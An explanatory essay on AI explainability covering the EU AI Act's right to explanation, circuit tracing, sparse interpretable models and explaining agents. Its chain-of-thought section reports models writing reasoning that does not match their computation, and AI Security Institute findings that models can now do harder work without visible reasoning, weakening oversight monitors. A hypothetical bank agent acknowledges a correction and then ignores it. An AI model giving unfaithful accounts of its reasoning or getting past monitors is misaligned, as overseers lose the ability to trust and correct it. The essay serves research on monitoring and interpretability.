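Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes using a system's output, such as a loan officer's decision that takes a credit score into account. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This, too, is a duty to inform a person, and a bank could meet it with either a white-box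 or a black-box model.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is outside those sections but depends on their definition of high-risk, so under this postponement people could dispute when applicants can first rely on it.

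## Whether the classifications fit large language models and agents

Most of the systems discussed so far take in one case and return one output, such as a refusal or a price. A large language model writes text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer of 200 tokens is therefore 200 outputs, each depending on the ones before it. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching a database or cancelling a booking, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Researchers drew up both classifications mainly for systems that classify or predict, so it is not obvious that either fits language models or agents.

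### Why language models fail all three levels of transparency

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its Claude models perform billions of computations for every word they write. A person doing one computation per second would need almost 32 years to do one billion, so these models are not simulatable.

They are not decomposable either. Their inputs are ordinary words, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) explains that the neurons inside a language model activate in unpredictable patterns that match no concept people use. One suspected cause is superposition, the idea that a network squeezes the computations of a much larger and tidier network into too few neurons. In the loan formula, −0.8 always means the points lost for a late payment, but a single weight in a language model can contribute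 differently to many unrelated computations.

Language models also don't meet either definition of algorithmic transparency. Nobody can guarantee that training found the best solution. An engineer can write down every operation a model performs, but nobody can work out from those operations what text the model will produce.

### What "post-hoc" means for a written answer

Kancharla sorts explanation methods for language models into four families, based on attention weights, gradients, scores from altering the input, and influential training examples. He says most techniques in use are post-hoc. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues say the same in *From Features to Actions* (2026), and add that many of these techniques need no access to the model's internals.

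The label is correct, but explaining a language model is a different task from explaining Kancharla's sentence classifier, which had only one output. Suppose a bank gives a language model a 1,000-token application and receives a 200-token letter. Scoring the influence of every earlier token on every token of the letter would produce about 220,000 numbers. Somebody has to decide which part of the letter needs explaining, because a refused applicant does not need to know why it contains the word "unfortunately".

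The question "what" makes the designer specify whether the explanation should cover one word, the refusal or the whole letter. The model-based classification does not help with that choice.

### Circuit tracing

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Because the network is already trained, their methods are post-hoc in timing, but they aim to describe its mechanism, which Lipton classed as transparency.

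A prominent example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The correct answer alone does not show whether the model had memorised a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" or first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

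Their method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes, builds an easier model to read in place of parts of the original. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the layers that process each token's information between the attention steps. A transcoder has a very large number of units, called features, but training penalises it for using many at once, so each feature tends to respond to something specific.
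2. Run the prompt, and freeze the remaining non-linear parts of the network at the values they took. For this prompt, the effect of one feature on another is now a simple multiplication.
3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the possible next tokens, and drop the negligible contributions. The result is an attribution graph.
4. Label the features, group those that belong together, and suppress or strengthen some of them to see whether the output changes as the graph implies.

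In step 3, the contribution of feature s to a later feature or token t is

contribution = activity of s × effective weight from s to t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 5 and an effective weight of 0.6 towards "Austin". It then contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the score for "Austin". The loan formula uses the same arithmetic, but its weights hold for every applicant, while the 0.6 holds only for this prompt, because a different prompt would freeze the network at different values.

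The graph for the Dallas question contained an intermediate step through Texas. If the model uses this step, suppressing the Texas features should make "Austin" less likely. According to Seven Mental's summary, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey's team confirmed their findings with experiments of this kind, but the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

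Circuit tracing fits clearly on the usual axes, since it is model-specific, needs white-box access and explains one prompt at a time. It is also an explanation by simplification, because the transcoder is a surrogate for part of the model. Gao and colleagues object that such circuits "may reflect the chosen abstractions" as well as the model's real mechanisms, and that the method does not fully explain why attention picks out particular tokens. The experiments in step 4 partly answer this by providing a check on the surrogate's reasons, which an ordinary surrogate tree lacks. If the Texas step existed only in the surrogate, the surrogate would probably have predicted the results of those experiments wrongly.

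The graphs are made for specialists. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. Two other projects automate some of that work. *ADAG* (2026) groups features and describes each group in plain language, and *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) uses a language model to label each feature from the tokens that activate it most, with labels such as "identifying JSON syntax". Such labels make the graph easier to read, but the reader then also depends on a second black box to label the features correctly.

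### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. It looks like an ideal explanation because anyone can read it and it comes from the model that produces the answer. It is also not post-hoc in the usual sense. Unlike a reason the model gives afterwards, the steps can affect the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of its input.

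But the steps a model writes need not match the computation behind them. Anthropic's summary describes a maths problem in which researchers used circuit tracing to find that Claude had started from the number the calculation was supposed to reach and then produced steps that led there. Someone who read only the steps would have thought Claude had used them to find the answer. The researchers also found that when Claude writes rhyming verse, it chooses the last word of a line first and then writes the line to end on it, which a reader could not see from the poem either.

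*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Developers train models on explanations that people have written or approved, but those people cannot see how the model works, so training rewards convincing explanations whether or not they are accurate.

Many researchers still thought a model's written reasoning was worth reading. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended checking it for signs that the model intends to misbehave, but warned that this misses some cases and that developers could easily lose the ability to do this.

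Reading a model's written steps is most informative when the model cannot solve the problem without them, because some of the computation then has to pass through the text. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence that this is true of fewer and fewer problems. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One result, reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

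OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can do without writing its reasoning down. Some changes in architecture have a similar effect. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and this ability. OpenAI calls the ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. A model that could do without written steps may still rely on them when it writes them.

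The problem is worse for the refused applicant than these results suggest, because her case needs only three multiplications and a sum, which a current model can probably do without writing anything. If a language model made the decision and listed its reasons, those reasons would be least trustworthy in simple cases like hers, even though the bank would find them easiest to check.

Researchers are trying to improve written reasoning as well as read it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for written steps that differ from what happened inside the model. The method works only if the traced circuit is right. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. It improved monitoring for all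 three models they tested, whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. But the reward resembles fidelity more than faithfulness, so it could favour a text that predicts the output but gives the wrong reason, like the overdraft surrogate.

### Language models built to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the problem by training language models with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark.

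For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. They replaced the activity of every other part with its average value, which removed any information about the case. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

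The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and a person can follow all of it:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position.
3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

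Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. The researchers predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists as if they were simple ones, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten tokens. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting what a model will do in untried cases is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

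Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many parameters. They say that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Rudin's argument that using a white-box model often sacrifices little accuracy does not apply to these models.

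These models are also not white-box as a whole. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team chose three that looked simple. The more complicated circuits still spread some concepts over several neurons. The researchers can read only a few narrow behaviours, a scope between local and global that fits Sokol and Flach's middle category well.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model. This is close to decomposability as Lipton defined it. The paper also counts the zero weights, which are trivial to explain, in its total share of explainable parameters, but the share among the non-zero weights matters more for understanding how a model works.

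Concept-bottleneck language models apply the design from the pathology example, with its readable final step, to text. This is harder because the next word of a letter can depend on almost anything, while a few dozen concepts may be enough to classify a tissue slide. If the designers let information outside the named concepts reach the final step so that the model writes well, those concepts no longer explain the whole output.

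A sparse model can also help to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing model, with simple links that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A model built for transparency is therefore a post-hoc tool when it is used to explain another model's output.

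### Agents

Suppose the bank lets an agent handle applications. The agent looks up our applicant's record and finds two late payments. She sends proof that both were the credit agency's mistakes, and the agent thanks her for the correction. It then enters two late payments into the loan formula anyway, gets a score of −1.1, and refuses her the loan. With the corrected record, she would have scored 0.5 and got the loan.

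The formula is completely transparent, and a letter saying that late payments lowered her score by 1.6 points would describe the calculation correctly. But the letter would not reveal the fault, which happened two steps earlier. Someone has to look at the order of events to find it.

Chaduvula and colleagues make this the difference between explaining a prediction and explaining an agent. They write an agent's run as

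τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it observes afterwards. For a single prediction, "what" means the inputs that influenced an output. For an agent, it means why the agent took this action now, given its memory and the other actions open to it. A counterfactual changes too. The useful one for our applicant concerns an alternative step, since the agent would have approved her if it had updated the record before using the formula.

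With agents, "when" can also mean between two steps, while there is still time to stop the agent, as well as before deployment or after an incident. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The audience, or "who", is then a machine, which none of the lists of audiences includes.

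To compare old and new methods, Chaduvula's team examined agents on two sets of tasks, airline customer service and web search. A language model read the log of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six faults the log contained. In the airline tasks, losing track of the current state, as in the loan example, was the fault most closely linked to failure. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, and runs without it 74%.

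These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper's results table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. The web tasks provide even less evidence, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. Wrong tool choices appeared only in failed runs, but if they were unrelated to success, they would still have been absent from both successful runs about 29% of the time.

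The researchers then applied an older method to the same marks, training a logistic regression to predict success from the six faults and computing SHAP scores. Incorrect use of tools ranked third in importance, yet runs with that fault succeeded more often than runs without it (70% against 57%). The ranking also could not show where any particular run had gone wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues rightly conclude that explanations of agents have to use the whole log, but their comparison was uneven. The six yes-or-no marks contain no information about the order of steps, so no method could have used them to locate a fault within a run.

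A log is a reliable account of what an agent did because the surrounding software records each action, but it does not show why this agent kept the old figure. To find out why, an investigator has to use the agent's written reasoning, despite its weaknesses, or examine the model. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend checking an agent's stated intentions against its later actions, which would catch this agent because it acknowledged the correction and then ignored it. They also recommend supplying every explanation with its context and evidence of its reliability.

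### Keep the division, add a class or start again

Kancharla and Chaduvula's team keep the division between white-box models and post-hoc explanation. The division still works for sorting models, but it clearly puts every large language model in general use on the post-hoc side, so it cannot help anyone choose between these models or between ways of explaining them.

One remedy is to add a third class for models that explain themselves. Written reasoning seems to need this class, since it comes from the model but does not make the model readable. Madsen and colleagues go further, arguing that neither white-box models nor post-hoc explanation has been fruitful and that researchers should look for new approaches.

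They object that usually only part of a white-box network is readable. In older designs with attention, for instance, a black-box network has already mixed the words together before the attention weights are applied. They add that most companies lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models. They also criticize post-hoc methods, describing a cycle in which researchers propose a technique and others then debunk it. One example is probing, which tests whether a network's activations contain information such as parts of speech. Some studies found that probes did equally well on untrained networks.

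They describe three alternatives, all of which start from what would normally be a black box:

| Approach | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to explain faithfully | Train the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes accurate for it | The explanation can become a code for the answer |
| Make faithfulness measurable | Train the model so that anyone can test an explanation of it | Finding the best explanation takes a lot of computation |
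| Self-explanation | The model writes its own explanation | No known way to make it faithful |

The difficulty in the first row arises when one network selects the important words and another makes a decision from them. If they are trained together, the first could learn to encode the decision in its selection, for example by selecting a comma for every refusal and a full stop for every approval. The selection would then predict the decision perfectly without explaining it.

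Measurable faithfulness is the most convincing proposal. Tests that delete words can mislead, because a network that has never seen sentences with gaps may react to the gaps. Developers can prevent this by hiding random words during training. Researchers have done so with existing language models, including GPT-2, without changing their architecture. The model is still a black box and the explanation is still post-hoc, but a user can now check whether the explanation is faithful.

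Madsen and colleagues expect the old approaches to remain in use for cases such as linear regression, and they present their alternatives as early ideas. Developments since 2024 fit their proposals fairly well. Bakker and Anwar's training stage is close to the first row, although they apply it to self-explanations. Madsen and colleagues' strongest point is that developers can train a model with explanation in mind without making it readable, a possibility the old division leaves out.

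A third class would not be enough, however, because the properties that occur together in the loan formula occur separately in language models:

| Explanation | Comes from the model itself | When it is available | Reflects the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan formula | Yes | Before the output | Yes |
| Circuit tracing | No, partly from a surrogate | After | Where experiments on the model confirm it |
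| Circuit in a sparse model | Yes, but researchers have to isolate it | After | Largely, for simple tasks |
| Reasoning written before an answer | Yes | Before | Not reliably |
| Agent's log | No, from the surrounding software | During the run | For actions, but not for the reasons behind them |

No two rows match, so a single label for self-explaining models would be as crude as "post-hoc". It is better to use "white-box" only for models and to record the source, timing and evidence of each explanation separately, as the schemes with several dimensions do.

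The same applies to parts of a system. A bank can have an agent collect the documents and the loan formula make the decision. The decision is then white-box, and the log records which figures the agent passed on. Only the agent's reading of the documents remains opaque, and the applicant can check those figures if the bank shows them to her before using them.
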